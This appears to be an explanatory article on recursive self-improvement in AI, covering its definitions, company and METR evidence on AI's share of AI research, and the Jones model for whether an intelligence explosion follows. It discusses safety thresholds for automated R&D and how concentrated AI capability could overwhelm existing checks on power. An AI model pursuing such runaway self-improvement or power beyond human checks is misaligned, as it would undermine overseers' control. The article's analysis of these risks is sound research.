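# Recursive self-improvement in AI and the distribution of economic power

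## What recursive self-improvement and economic power mean

Recursive self-improvement is the process in which artificial intelligence (AI) systems help design their successors, which then contribute more to the design of the next generation. The idea is about sixty years old, but it has become a practical matter because the companies that build AI now hand much of their programming, and some of their research, to their existing models. Faster progress would change what AI can do, and could also change who holds economic power within and between countries.

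The mathematician I. J. Good set out the basic argument in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses every intellectual activity of any person, however clever. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine would design better machines than people can. Good concluded that "there would then unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'" that would leave human intelligence far behind. After people built the first ultraintelligent machine, such machines would design all the later ones, on principles that Good declined to guess at.

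Most of Good's argument follows from his definition, since a machine that beats people at everything beats them at designing machines. His claim that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow needs more support. As the philosopher Toby Ord points out in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), the argument assumes that the step can repeat, with each machine building a better designer than itself. The gains must also stay large enough to build on one another, which may not happen if each improvement is harder to find than the last. Good's definition is also stricter than the argument requires, since a machine that wrote bad poetry could still start the process if it were good enough at AI research.

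The phrase "recursive self-improvement" came later. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, call its origin unclear but credit Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of AI, with popularizing it and plausibly coining it. In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001), Yudkowsky listed "recursive self-enhancement" among the reasons an AI might quickly pass the human level, along with extra hardware and the speed of transistors compared with neurons. By December 2008, in the essay *Permitted Possibilities and Locality*, Yudkowsky was using the now-standard phrase for a cascade in which an AI applies its increased intelligence to its own code and becomes more intelligent still.

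That essay was part of a debate with the economist Robin Hanson that was already partly about who would gain. Yudkowsky understood Hanson to expect the benefits to spread through a world economy of trading partners and suppliers. Yudkowsky expected them to stay where they arose, because AI systems built on different designs would struggle to share what they had learned, let alone use changes in one another's code.

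Current AI development bears little resemblance to a program editing itself. A company uses one model to help build another, while its staff set the goals and buy the chips. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, asks what the "self" in "recursive self-improvement" refers to, and suggests that the answer depends largely on where one draws the boundary of the system. There may be little self-improvement if the system is a single finished model, but the loop is easy to see if the system is a whole company, with its models, employees and data centres. Ord uses the term to cover both an AI that improves its own files and an AI that helps to build an entirely new system.

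### Competing definitions

In its broadest sense, recursive self-improvement describes any technology that contributes to its own improvement, which includes almost every technology. Better computer chips power better chip-design tools, for example, but nobody calls the chip industry an intelligence explosion. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) use this older feedback loop as a comparison in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*

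A much narrower definition requires full automation. According to Cunningham and colleagues, Marina Favaro and Jack Clark of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reserved the term in 2026 for a technology that has completely automated its own improvement. By that definition, a company whose models did 95 percent of its research would still not have achieved recursive self-improvement.

Other writers care mainly about speed and mean a feedback loop that accelerates, whether or not people still take part in it. In a comment on the essay *Sustained Strong Recursion*, Yudkowsky insisted that recursion is not the same as accelerating growth. Without recursion, the level of a technology depends only on time, y = F(t), as when engineers of fixed ability keep working at it. With recursion, the rate of progress depends on the level already reached, dy/dt = F(y). Whether progress then accelerates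 depends on F. A compiler, which translates a programmer's code into machine instructions, can optimise its own code. It then runs faster but is no better at finding further optimisations, so the process stops.

The term "recursive self-improvement" by itself therefore implies neither full automation nor acceleration. Ord applies it even where people still do almost all of the work or where the gains soon fade. Cunningham and colleagues supply several more precise terms.

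They call AI research *automatable* when AI systems can make technical improvements on their own that are at least as good as those of human researchers, at the same cost. It is *automated* only once AI systems do the work. Years could separate the two, because companies reorganise slowly and a regulator might insist on human researchers long after machines could replace them. A system that matches a good researcher but needs computing power that costs ten times the researcher's salary does not meet the definition of automatable.

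*Self-sustaining acceleration* means that AI systems can speed up AI progress on their own, without any growth in outside inputs such as human researchers or the computing power that developers use for training. Rapid progress is not enough to show this, because developers hire more people and buy more chips every year, and those extra inputs alone could explain it. The rate of progress must also increase. A technology that triples in efficiency every year is growing exponentially, but its growth rate is constant. If its efficiency tripled in one year and grew fivefold in the next, with no additional people or chips, that would be acceleration.

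The phrase *intelligence explosion* now has two meanings. Cunningham and colleagues use it in a mathematical sense, for capabilities that go to infinity in finite time. Chan and colleagues, who include researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, use it for a dramatic AI-driven speed-up that fits years of advances into months or less. The second kind could happen without the first. Ord is not sure that anyone in the field expects a real quantity to become infinite. A model whose curve goes to infinity must stop matching reality before that point, though it may describe events well until it does.

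### How developers build a model

A frontier developer is a company, such as Anthropic, Google or OpenAI, that trains AI models at or near the highest level of capability. Its main physical resource is compute (computing hardware and the use of it), which it divides among training, experiments and running finished models.

Training begins with pretraining. A language model starts as a network with billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. The network predicts each next piece of an enormous body of text and other data, and an algorithm adjusts the parameters to reduce the errors. AI systems can filter the data, write more of it and program the software that manages the training run. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, count filtering and writing training data as a form of recursive improvement, even where people still do the rest. The run remains a long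 physical process on a large cluster of chips, although better methods can shorten it.

Post-training turns this raw predictor into a useful assistant or agent. One important method, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, uses problems whose answers a computer can check. The model attempts a mathematics problem or writes a piece of code, a program marks the result right or wrong, and further training makes the patterns behind successful attempts more likely. Salvaggio credits this method with several recent gains in coding and mathematics, but cautions that gains on checkable tasks may not extend to everything else research requires. In post-training, AI systems can write the problems, build the practice environments and grade work that has no simple answer key.

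Researchers run experiments before and between the big training runs. To test a new method, they usually train small models with and without the change, compare the results and estimate what would happen at full scale. An AI system can propose the change, write the code, launch the test and interpret the results. It can also choose what to try next, a skill that people in the field call research taste. Ord mentions two early examples of AI contributing to the methods themselves. In 2016 researchers used AI to find better optimisation algorithms for training neural networks, and in 2022 they used it to design a more efficient way of multiplying matrices, an operation that models perform constantly.

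Running a finished model is called inference. A developer uses compute for inference when the model answers customers' questions and when copies of it work on the developer's own research. The compute available for inference in effect sets the size of the AI workforce. With twice as many chips, a developer can run roughly twice as many copies. Software that halves the number of chips each copy needs has the same effect, and AI systems can help write that software.

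Algorithmic efficiency measures gains in training methods. Cunningham and colleagues write it as A and define it as the inverse of the training compute needed to reach a given level of capability. If a new method reaches last year's level with half the compute, A has doubled. Genewein and colleagues multiply these gains by the growth in hardware to get what they call effective compute, reasoning that better algorithms help a developer in roughly the same way as more chips.

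AI can also help design better chips, but that feedback loop is slower. Chan and colleagues observe that a developer can use an improved model for further research almost immediately, whereas new hardware usually requires years of manufacturing and construction.

### Elasticity

Whether the loop strengthens or weakens depends on how strongly each stage responds to the one before it. Economists measure this response as an elasticity, which is the percentage by which an output changes when one input rises by one percent and the other inputs stay the same.

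Suppose the elasticity of new discoveries with respect to research effort is 0.5, so one percent more effort produces about 0.5 percent more discoveries. If the elasticity stays the same over larger changes, doubling the effort multiplies discoveries by 2^0.5, or about 1.41, and a laboratory must quadruple its effort to double its discoveries. Now suppose a one percent rise in AI capability adds 0.4 percent to the laboratory's research effort. Discoveries then rise by 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2 percent. Because elasticities multiply along a chain like this, Cunningham and colleagues measure the strength of a feedback loop by the product of the elasticities around it.

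The elasticity for researchers alone assumes that other inputs stay the same. If a laboratory doubles its researchers without adding compute, they may have to wait for chips, and the elasticity includes the effect of that wait. An elasticity can also change, so a value measured while AI does a tenth of the research may be a poor guide to what happens when it does nine tenths.

### Labour share, rent and economic power

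The labour share is the part of national income that employers pay to workers. The rest goes to the owners of capital, such as buildings, machines and software, and to the owners of firms with market power. Workers' standard of living can rise even as their share falls. Suppose national income is 100 and workers receive 60. If AI doubled national income to 200 and total wages rose to 90, workers would earn 50 percent more, but their share would fall from 60 to 45 percent.

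When a firm minimises its costs, and doubling all its inputs would double its output, each input's share of spending equals the elasticity of output with respect to that input. Cunningham and colleagues use this standard result to link research budgets to elasticities. By the same reasoning, the labour share equals the elasticity of output with respect to labour in a simple model of a whole economy with competitive markets. How that share changes as AI spreads then depends largely on whether output becomes less responsive to human work. The labour share can differ from this elasticity when firms have market power, because a firm that can charge more than its full costs keeps some income that is not a payment for any input.

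That extra income is one form of economic rent, which is income above what is needed to keep a resource in use. Rent usually exists because rivals cannot supply the same thing. Suppose a chipmaker would still make a chip at a price of $10,000, which covers all its costs and an ordinary return for investors, but sells it for $30,000 because no competitor has an equivalent. The other $20,000 is rent. Workers can earn rent too. For example, a sought-after researcher might be willing to do the same job for a tenth of the pay. High margins alone do not prove that a firm earns rent. A developer spends a great deal on training a model and little on each answer, so part of the margin on each answer only recovers the cost of training.

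Economic power is control over productive resources and over the terms on which others can use them or sell their work. It is broader than income. Someone who owns shares in a chipmaker through a pension fund receives a little of its profit but has almost no say in who can buy the chips. An AI developer that loses money can still decide which customers get its best model, what they pay, and whether to keep the model for its own research.

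Recursive self-improvement could shift this power between workers and owners, among firms, and among states. Workers' power would depend on how much employers will pay for human labour as AI systems take over more tasks, and on who owns those systems.

The firms competing for economic power include AI developers, the companies that supply their chips and data centres, and the businesses that buy AI services. Cunningham and colleagues raise the possibility that small differences in technical skill between developers could grow into large differences in capability and power. Genewein and colleagues describe an opposing effect, in which customers can switch freely between suppliers if the work that today's best models can do becomes cheap and standardised. Open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained parameters so that others can run and modify them, make switching easier.

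States depend on AI for both military strength and income, and some have far more access than others to chips and leading developers. Chan and colleagues argue that existing checks on power, both within and between states, work only while no actor can vastly out-think and out-execute the rest. They add that spreading AI capabilities among many actors could help preserve those checks.

Power can spread out in one of these respects while concentrating in another. Strong competition among developers could eliminate their rents and pass the gains to customers, yet still leave many workers with less bargaining power. A government could have the world's most profitable AI company on its territory but little control over what the company does.

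## How much AI now contributes to building its successors

Most of what outsiders know about AI's share in AI research comes from internal figures that Anthropic and OpenAI published in 2026. Both companies sell the models they are assessing, and they chose which figures to publish. The main independent check comes from Model Evaluation and Threat Research (METR), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests frontier models. The companies' figures are still worth examining stage by stage, because AI does far more at some stages of research than at others.

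### Writing code

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) reports that Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code merged into the company's shared codebase as of May 2026. The share was in the low single digits before February 2025, when Anthropic released a preview of Claude Code, an agent that can edit files and run commands on its own. The number of lines each engineer merged per day had barely changed for years before it began to climb in 2025. By the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer was merging eight times as much code per day as in 2024.

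Anthropic says the eightfold increase in code almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. In July an author at METR (2026) listed several possible reasons. AI may need more than twice as many lines as a person to do the same job. It may also speed people up more than twentyfold on low-stakes code that nobody would have written before and that is worth only 5 to 20 percent as much as normal code. Some researchers may produce code that doesn't help their research because they enjoy having an AI write it.

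Suppose an engineer who used to merge 100 lines of code a day now merges 800. If the AI's code is twice as long as it needs to be, those 800 lines are equivalent to 400. If 300 of those 400 are low-stakes code worth a tenth as much per line as the rest, the day's output is worth 100 + 30 = 130 of the old lines, a gain of 30 percent. More favorable assumptions give a much larger gain, and we can't tell from the line count which assumptions are right.

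One of Anthropic's examples shows the difficulty. In April 2026 Claude produced more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors a thousandfold, and the engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to do the same. But Anthropic presents this as work that would not have happened without AI. The fixes were useful, but presumably not useful enough for the company to have spent four years of an engineer's time on them.

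Programming is also only part of a researcher's job. If it took up a third of their time and AI made it eight times faster, with everything else unchanged, the same work would take about 71 percent as long, an overall speedup of about 1.4 times.

Many Anthropic employees think that Claude's code was worse than their colleagues' in late 2025 and about equal by mid-2026, though not all agree. Claude now reviews every proposed code change. Anthropic ran the reviewer on old code and found that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai.

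### Debugging and running experiments

Agents have also taken over much of the troubleshooting. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) describes office hours that teams held for researchers with broken experiments. Attendance fell during 2026, and one team stopped holding them. Researchers also posted fewer requests in one of the main internal channels for technical help.

Anthropic describes a case in which a routine upgrade began to crash tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude a little text and access to the cluster. Claude tried one setting at a time until it found the obscure debugging flag that caused the crashes, then reproduced the fault and confirmed a fix. This took about two hours. Anthropic would normally expect such work to take two or three days.

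On the most open-ended tasks, Claude succeeded in 76 percent of sessions in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. In the rest, it needed correction or did not clearly succeed. A Claude model graded the sessions. OpenAI also reports rising success rates, but they are not comparable with Claude's because OpenAI counts a task as a success even if a person had to step in and leaves out sessions whose outcome was unclear. On tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, people intervened at least once in over half of the successes of OpenAI's agents.

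The amount of agent work has grown quickly. Before June 2026, OpenAI's agents ran for fewer hours in total than its research staff worked. By mid-August, the research organisation was using 3.1 eight-hour days of agent time for every human workday. The median researcher, ranked by agent use, used more than $600 of AI a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers, and the top tenth used more than $7,000. These figures measure running time and cost, so an agent that spends eight hours on a dead end still adds a full day to the total.

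The number of experiments per active experimenter at OpenAI has also risen, reaching its highest level in August 2026 in records that go back to January 2025. But the company's compute grew substantially over the same period, so the increase isn't due to agents alone.

AI does best when someone else has set the goal and a computer can check the result. Anthropic tests each new model by giving it code that trains a small AI system and asking it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. The model repeatedly rewrites and times the code. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 achieved an average speed-up of about 3 times. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52 times. A skilled human researcher needs four to eight hours to reach 4 times. The latest result is superhuman, but the task is small and well defined. A company's main training code has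 probably lost most of its easy inefficiencies already, so a 52-fold speed-up there is unlikely.

### Choosing ideas and setting direction

People still make most of the decisions about what to work on. OpenAI sorted its agents' output by phase of research, from deciding and designing to analysing and communicating results. Code for research and infrastructure dominated in January 2026. By August every category had grown, especially technical help and the monitoring of training runs, but high-level planning was still a very small fraction. The amount of text is a crude measure of influence, since a decision to cancel a project can take one sentence. But the pattern fits OpenAI's own account that people set the priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue.

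Anthropic has tried to test research judgement directly. It found 129 moments in real sessions from early 2026 when a researcher working with Claude took a wrong turn. It then showed various models the work up to that point and asked each for the next step. Another Claude model, which could see how the session had turned out, chose between the model's suggestion and the researcher's. Claude Opus 4.5, the company's best model in November 2025, won 51 percent of the time, and Mythos Preview won 64 percent. The trend between models is informative, but Anthropic acknowledges that the comparison with people is not, because it deliberately picked moments when the researcher had chosen badly.

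In April 2026 Anthropic also published an experiment in which agents ran a whole research project. The problem was whether a weak model can supervise the training of a stronger one. The floor was the weak supervisor's own performance, and the ceiling was the strong model's performance after training on correct answers. The score was the part of the gap that a method recovered:

(result − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

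Two human researchers recovered about 23 percent of the gap in roughly a week. The agents, which proposed hypotheses, tested them and shared findings with one another, recovered 97 percent after a combined 800 hours and about $18,000 of compute. However, people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the method did not transfer cleanly to models of the size Anthropic sells. The agents also had an exact score to aim at, which researchers do not have when choosing their next project.

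Anthropic reports that judgement remains Claude's weak point, with large gaps when it has to choose goals in both engineering and research. Claude's judgement also seems to be improving more slowly than its ability to complete open-ended tasks. Its win rate on the wrong-turn test rose by 13 percentage points between Opus 4.5 and Mythos Preview, while its success rate on the most open-ended tasks rose by 50 points in six months. However, the two scales measure different things, and with only 129 cases, luck could move a score by four points or more.

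How much this weakness matters depends on how research makes progress. Anthropic argues that great ideas are rare and that most advances are incremental, with researchers scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it. Even if Claude never acquires good judgement, people could spend nearly all their time on direction and leave the rest to agents. That works only if one person can keep track of what all the agents are doing. One Anthropic employee described days when everything breaks and "I realize I have no idea what I've been up to anymore."

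### How much faster researchers think they are

In March 2026 Anthropic polled 130 people from its research teams. The median respondent estimated that Mythos Preview let them produce about four times as much as they could without AI, on projects they would have pursued anyway. Anthropic found the answer plausible but expected the true gain to be somewhat lower. Outside the company, Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* is much more skeptical of the figure, since a real fourfold gain would be reason to expect very powerful AI far sooner.

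There are good reasons to be suspicious of staff surveys. In May, METR (2026) reviewed an earlier one that Anthropic had used in its February risk report, and concluded that it provided little evidence about the overall level of risk. METR criticised the small sample, the coarse questions and Anthropic's framing of them, and added that its own past research showed how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys.

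In a larger and more detailed survey published the same month, METR (2026) asked in three ways how much AI tools raised the value of what people produced. It also asked respondents what they spent on AI tools and how much they would have to be paid to go without them. Apart from the spending, these answers still rest on people's own impressions.

Controlled trials do not depend on anyone's impressions, but good ones have become hard to run. In early 2025 METR found that software tasks took developers 19 percent longer when they used AI, with a confidence interval from 2 to 39 percent. Those tools were far weaker than today's, so the result is now mostly of historical interest. When METR tried to repeat the study, it paid developers $50 an hour instead of $150, which probably affected who took part, and it could not reliably time developers who ran several agents at once. METR (2026) thinks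 AI was probably speeding developers up more by early 2026 than in early 2025, but describes its data as very weak evidence of how much.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The most thorough outside study so far is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November 2026. METR started from results rather than from what AI does at each step. It asked whether Anthropic's models were improving faster than before, then tried to work out why.

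A METR team equivalent to about two and a half full-time employees spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, from 12 August to 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The team interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and the use of AI. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict checked this person's work. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR could not freely examine Anthropic's internal systems or its unreleased models.

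The central measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's results on many benchmarks into one score. METR found that the scores of Anthropic's models have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did between March 2024 and October 2025 (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

The interval does not cover every source of doubt, because other ways of analysing the same data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. Overall, METR judged that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, and that a figure near 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising. It was less sure what this meant for messier real-world work. Anthropic's models also score near the maximum on more and more of the tests, which makes further progress harder to measure.

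When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, or that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than other developers do. Epoch AI, the research organisation that created the original index, describes the scores of the best public models since September 2024 as rising in a straight line, by 14 points a year. Unreleased models account for part of the difference. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that someone who looked only at Anthropic's public releases could see a single jump with Mythos and otherwise no change of pace. Newer internal models make that reading hard to defend, and they helped raise the estimate from about 1.7, in a recent Anthropic document, to 1.9.

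AI progress can speed up for reasons other than AI doing research. Epoch AI found an earlier acceleration in three of four measures of AI capability and traced it to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the recent acceleration at Anthropic, but thought that factors other than AI had probably contributed to it in late 2025. METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80 percent of the current acceleration, but called this judgement substantially uncertain.

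On the simplest reading, AI would account for 80 percent of the increase from the old pace of 1 to 1.9, so AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.7 times the old rate. This is still not self-sustaining acceleration, because Anthropic kept adding people and compute. METR also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training, although researchers spoke of "signs of life".

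Readers cannot check much of this because, according to METR, Anthropic removed most of the evidence behind METR's conclusions. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had done so. Anthropic described its cuts as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers", so they partly protect its competitive advantage. The missing material includes estimates of algorithmic progress, forecasts and details of bottlenecks. METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but the public cannot verify that conclusion.

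The cuts weaken support for the 80 percent figure more than for the 1.9, because METR could publish the benchmark analysis but not its reasons for giving AI most of the credit. Even the full evidence would not settle the question, since METR notes that much of it had several plausible interpretations. Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divides compute between safety and capabilities before METR reached a conclusion.

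### What Anthropic said in August

Three months earlier, in its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic had acknowledged that AI sped up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". It was less confident in this than before because its most concrete tests had begun to saturate and no longer registered improvements (Benzinga, 2026).

METR also read a private version of the report, which was less reassuring. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's central estimate in that version was just below two. Anthropic thought the estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall." METR calculated that one of the leading indicators in the private version implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

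The distinction matters because Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold that is met when the pace of progress doubles, plausibly because of AI. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's models of mid-July were low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. In early November, Anthropic wrote in the filing for its share sale that it "may imminently meet" the threshold for dramatic acceleration.

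Anthropic's public statement and METR's 1.9 do not flatly contradict each other. Anthropic was estimating how much AI speeds up its research, while METR's 1.9 compares current progress with past progress, whatever the cause. METR guesses that AI accounts for 80 percent of the speedup, which puts AI's contribution below two. The public report was misleading mainly in its tone of certainty, since readers could not have known how close the company's own estimate was to two.

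### From faster researchers to faster progress

If AI has roughly doubled the pace of progress, it must have sped up researchers by much more, because capability depends on training compute as well as on better methods. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, estimates how much more in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026). Suppose compute and better methods used to contribute equally to progress, one unit a year each. If compute still contributes one unit, doubling the total from two units to four requires three from better methods, so methods must improve three times as fast. If compute used to contribute only half as much as methods, methods must improve 2.5 times as fast. Cotra allows for a range of 2 to 3 times.

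Finding better methods takes labour and compute for experiments. If both matter equally, discoveries have an elasticity of 0.5 with respect to labour, so researchers must work four times as fast to double the rate of discovery and nine times as fast to triple it. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the boost from AI has to keep growing to hold the new pace. Cotra therefore settles on a speed-up of perhaps 10 times today, with wide uncertainty, and notes that Anthropic staff informally report about 12 times. Such reports have been unreliable, so the agreement gives Cotra's estimate only limited support.

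Others have made the same conversion and reached very different answers. Differences in how they define a researcher's speed-up cannot explain the whole spread.

| Who made the estimate | Speed-up of researchers needed to double overall progress |
|---|---|
| An author at METR, July 2026 | About 3.5 times |
| Redwood Research | About 5 times |
| Cotra | Perhaps 10 times, after several months of faster progress |
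| Anthropic, as Redwood Research interprets it | About 40 times |

The last figure comes from Anthropic's statement that doubling overall progress would take roughly ten times the gain it observed, which staff had put at about fourfold. Redwood Research thinks a 40-fold speed-up would do far more than double progress. The implications of a staff survey can therefore depend on which conversion is used. A true fourfold gain would be enough to double the pace under the July estimate but far too small under Anthropic's.

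Forecasters have struggled to keep up. Mowshowitz notes that Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher who studies AI timelines, had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. After METR's report, the writer Benjamin Todd extrapolated Anthropic's internal data and concluded that Claude could be leading the company's research by mid-2027 and that nearly full automation was plausible by the end of that year. OpenAI announced in September 2026 that it had built an automated "research intern" that can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, and it aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. According to *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026), the company's chief scientist called that same weekend for AI companies to slow down voluntarily and for governments to impose safety rules.

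## The equation that decides whether AI progress speeds up

If AI systems did all the work of improving AI software, every improvement would in effect enlarge the workforce looking for the next one. But the next one would probably be harder to find. Economists weigh these two effects with a standard equation, and most analyses of an intelligence explosion driven by software alone start from it.

### The Jones model

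The economist Charles Jones proposed the equation in 1995 to explain why economic growth stayed roughly constant in the twentieth century while the number of researchers grew exponentially. In Jones's model, ideas get harder to find, so an economy needs more and more researchers to keep growing at the same pace.

For AI software, the equation is

dA/dt = E^λ × A^(1−β)

Here A is algorithmic efficiency, dA/dt is the rate at which it improves, and E is research effort, which we can think of as the number of researchers. (A constant in front of the right-hand side would set the units.)

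Lambda (λ) is the elasticity of discoveries with respect to research effort. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make discoveries twice as fast. Economists usually expect λ to be below 1, because researchers duplicate one another's work and cannot always work in parallel.

The role of beta (β) is easier to see if we divide both sides by A, which gives the growth rate of efficiency:

(dA/dt) / A = E^λ / A^β

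If β is 1 and the number of researchers stays the same, the growth rate halves each time efficiency doubles. If β were zero, past discoveries would not make new ones harder to find.

For the growth rate to stay constant, E^λ has to rise as fast as A^β. This means that λ times the growth rate of effort must equal β times the growth rate of efficiency, so

growth rate of A / growth rate of E = λ/β = r

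The returns to research effort, r, is the growth rate of efficiency in a field divided by the growth rate of the number of researchers. If efficiency improves steadily by 30 percent a year while the number of researchers grows by 20 percent a year, r is 1.5.

As long as people do the research, an r above 1 means that efficiency grows faster than the workforce. Efficiency's growth rate rises, and progress accelerates, only if the workforce starts to grow faster.

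### Closing the loop

Full automation changes this because the size of the workforce then depends on A. If A measures inference efficiency, doubling A doubles E, because the same chips can run twice as many copies of a model. The link is less certain if a developer improves training efficiency instead. The same chips then produce a more capable model but no extra copies, and it is unclear how many ordinary researchers a better one is worth. Chan and colleagues assume that the effective number of researchers still rises in proportion to A, but call this assumption potentially questionable.

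If effort is proportional to A, we can replace E with A in the growth equation, so the growth rate is proportional to A^λ / A^β, or A^(λ−β). The growth rate rises as A rises if λ is greater than β, that is, if r is greater than 1.

*The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) uses a more general version in which effort is proportional to A^c. Progress then accelerates if c × r > 1. If r were 1.4, c would have to be above about 0.71, so doubling training efficiency would have to increase research effort at least as much as adding 64 percent more researchers would.

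Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson illustrate the possible outcomes with a toy model in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), published by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI. The model starts with one AI researcher that writes one paper a month. Two papers contain enough new ideas to double the software's efficiency, so the same chips can then run two AI researchers. Whether progress then speeds up depends on how many papers the following doublings take.

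| Papers needed for successive doublings | Months each doubling takes | r | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 6, 18 | 2, 3, 4.5 | 0.63 | Progress fades |
| 2, 4, 8 | 2, 2, 2 | 1 | Growth stays exponential |
| 2, 3, 4.5 | 2, 1.5, 1.1 | 1.7 | Progress accelerates |

Ideas get harder to find in all three cases, but progress accelerates in the last one because the workforce doubles each time while the work needed rises by only 50%.

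In the accelerating case, r must eventually fall below 1, because software on a fixed stock of chips can only get so efficient. If r never fell, infinitely many doublings would fit into eight months. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* uses a range of 6 to 16 orders of magnitude for the gains still available after full automation, or a millionfold to ten quadrillion-fold. The range is this wide mostly because so little is known about the limit.

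Progress can also be very fast for a while even if r is below 1. Suppose r is 0.7 and the first doubling after full automation takes a month. Each later doubling takes about 35 percent longer than the one before, but software still becomes about 30 times as efficient in ten months. Forethought very roughly compares that to a year of recent AI progress from all sources, including more and better chips. This progress would also start from AI that could already do all AI research.

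### A tenfold speed-up in 17 months

Chan and colleagues use the model to estimate how quickly progress could accelerate. They average Ho and Whitfill's central estimates for three fields of AI, which gives λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, so r is about 1.39.

The difference between λ and β is 0.39, so each doubling of A multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.39, or about 1.31, and the next doubling takes 76 percent as long. For the growth rate to rise tenfold, A has to double about 8.5 times (log₂(10)/0.39), which Chan and colleagues round up to nine.

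They assume that the first doubling takes 4.5 months, which is a recent estimate of how long training efficiency takes to double from better software alone. The next doublings take about 3.4, 2.6 and 2.0 months, and so on. All nine take

4.5 × (1 − 0.76^9) / (1 − 0.76) ≈ 17 months

At that point, progress that takes a year at today's pace would take about five weeks. Two months later, progress in the model becomes infinite, so the model can't be right for much longer than the period in the example.

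The 4.5-month starting point is arguably cautious, because it reflects today's pace with human researchers, and full automation would suddenly enlarge the workforce. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI alone can generate about 10^13 tokens (short pieces of text) a day, and that a model needs about 500,000 tokens to do a day of a researcher's work. That is equivalent to 20 million researchers, though they allow for a factor of ten in either direction. Forethought guesses that such a workforce could shorten the doubling time to a month or two. If the first doubling took one month, the tenfold speed-up would take about four months instead of 17.

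However, the example includes only one bottleneck, diminishing returns. Compute for experiments could be another. Whitfill and Wu (2025) examine this possibility in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, using data from four AI developers.

The value of λ is also suspicious. If λ is 1.40, doubling the number of researchers makes discoveries come 2.6 times as fast, which conflicts with the usual assumption that researchers get in one another's way. Ho and Whitfill themselves describe an exponent above 1 as unrealistic. *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D* (2022) lists many earlier estimates from other fields, ranging from 0.10 to 0.85.

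The data provide very little support for such a high value. *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) explains that if effort and efficiency both grow exponentially, we can work out only the ratio of λ to β, because large values of both fit the data as well as small values of both. Its median estimate of λ for computer vision is 1.41, with a 90 percent interval from 0.29 to 6.02.

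The example changes a lot if λ is lower. The table below repeats the calculation with other values.

| λ | β | r | Time until progress is ten times faster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.40 | 1.01 | 1.39 | 17 months |
| 1.00 | 0.72 | 1.39 | 23 months |
| 0.50 | 0.36 | 1.39 | 44 months |
| 1.00 | 1.01 | 0.99 | Never |

If we cut λ to 1 and leave β unchanged, the acceleration disappears. But it is probably fairer to lower both and keep their ratio, r, the same, because we have some data on the ratio. Progress then still accelerates, but a tenfold speed-up takes two to four years. So r determines whether progress accelerates, and the difference between λ and β, which is much harder to measure, determines how quickly.

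### Estimates of r

The best data come from Stockfish, an open-source chess program that has improved steadily since 2013. Its developers test proposed changes on a platform that publishes the number of tests completed each day. Erdil and colleagues converted Stockfish's ratings into a measure of efficiency and used the number of tests to measure effort. They found λ = 0.39 and β = 0.48, which gives an r of about 0.83.

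The standard error is 0.15, so the true value could be 1 or slightly more. If AI research had the same λ and β as Stockfish, each doubling after full automation would take about 6 percent longer than the last. But improving a chess program may not be much like improving a language model, and the number of tests reflects how many experiments were run more than how many people worked on the program.

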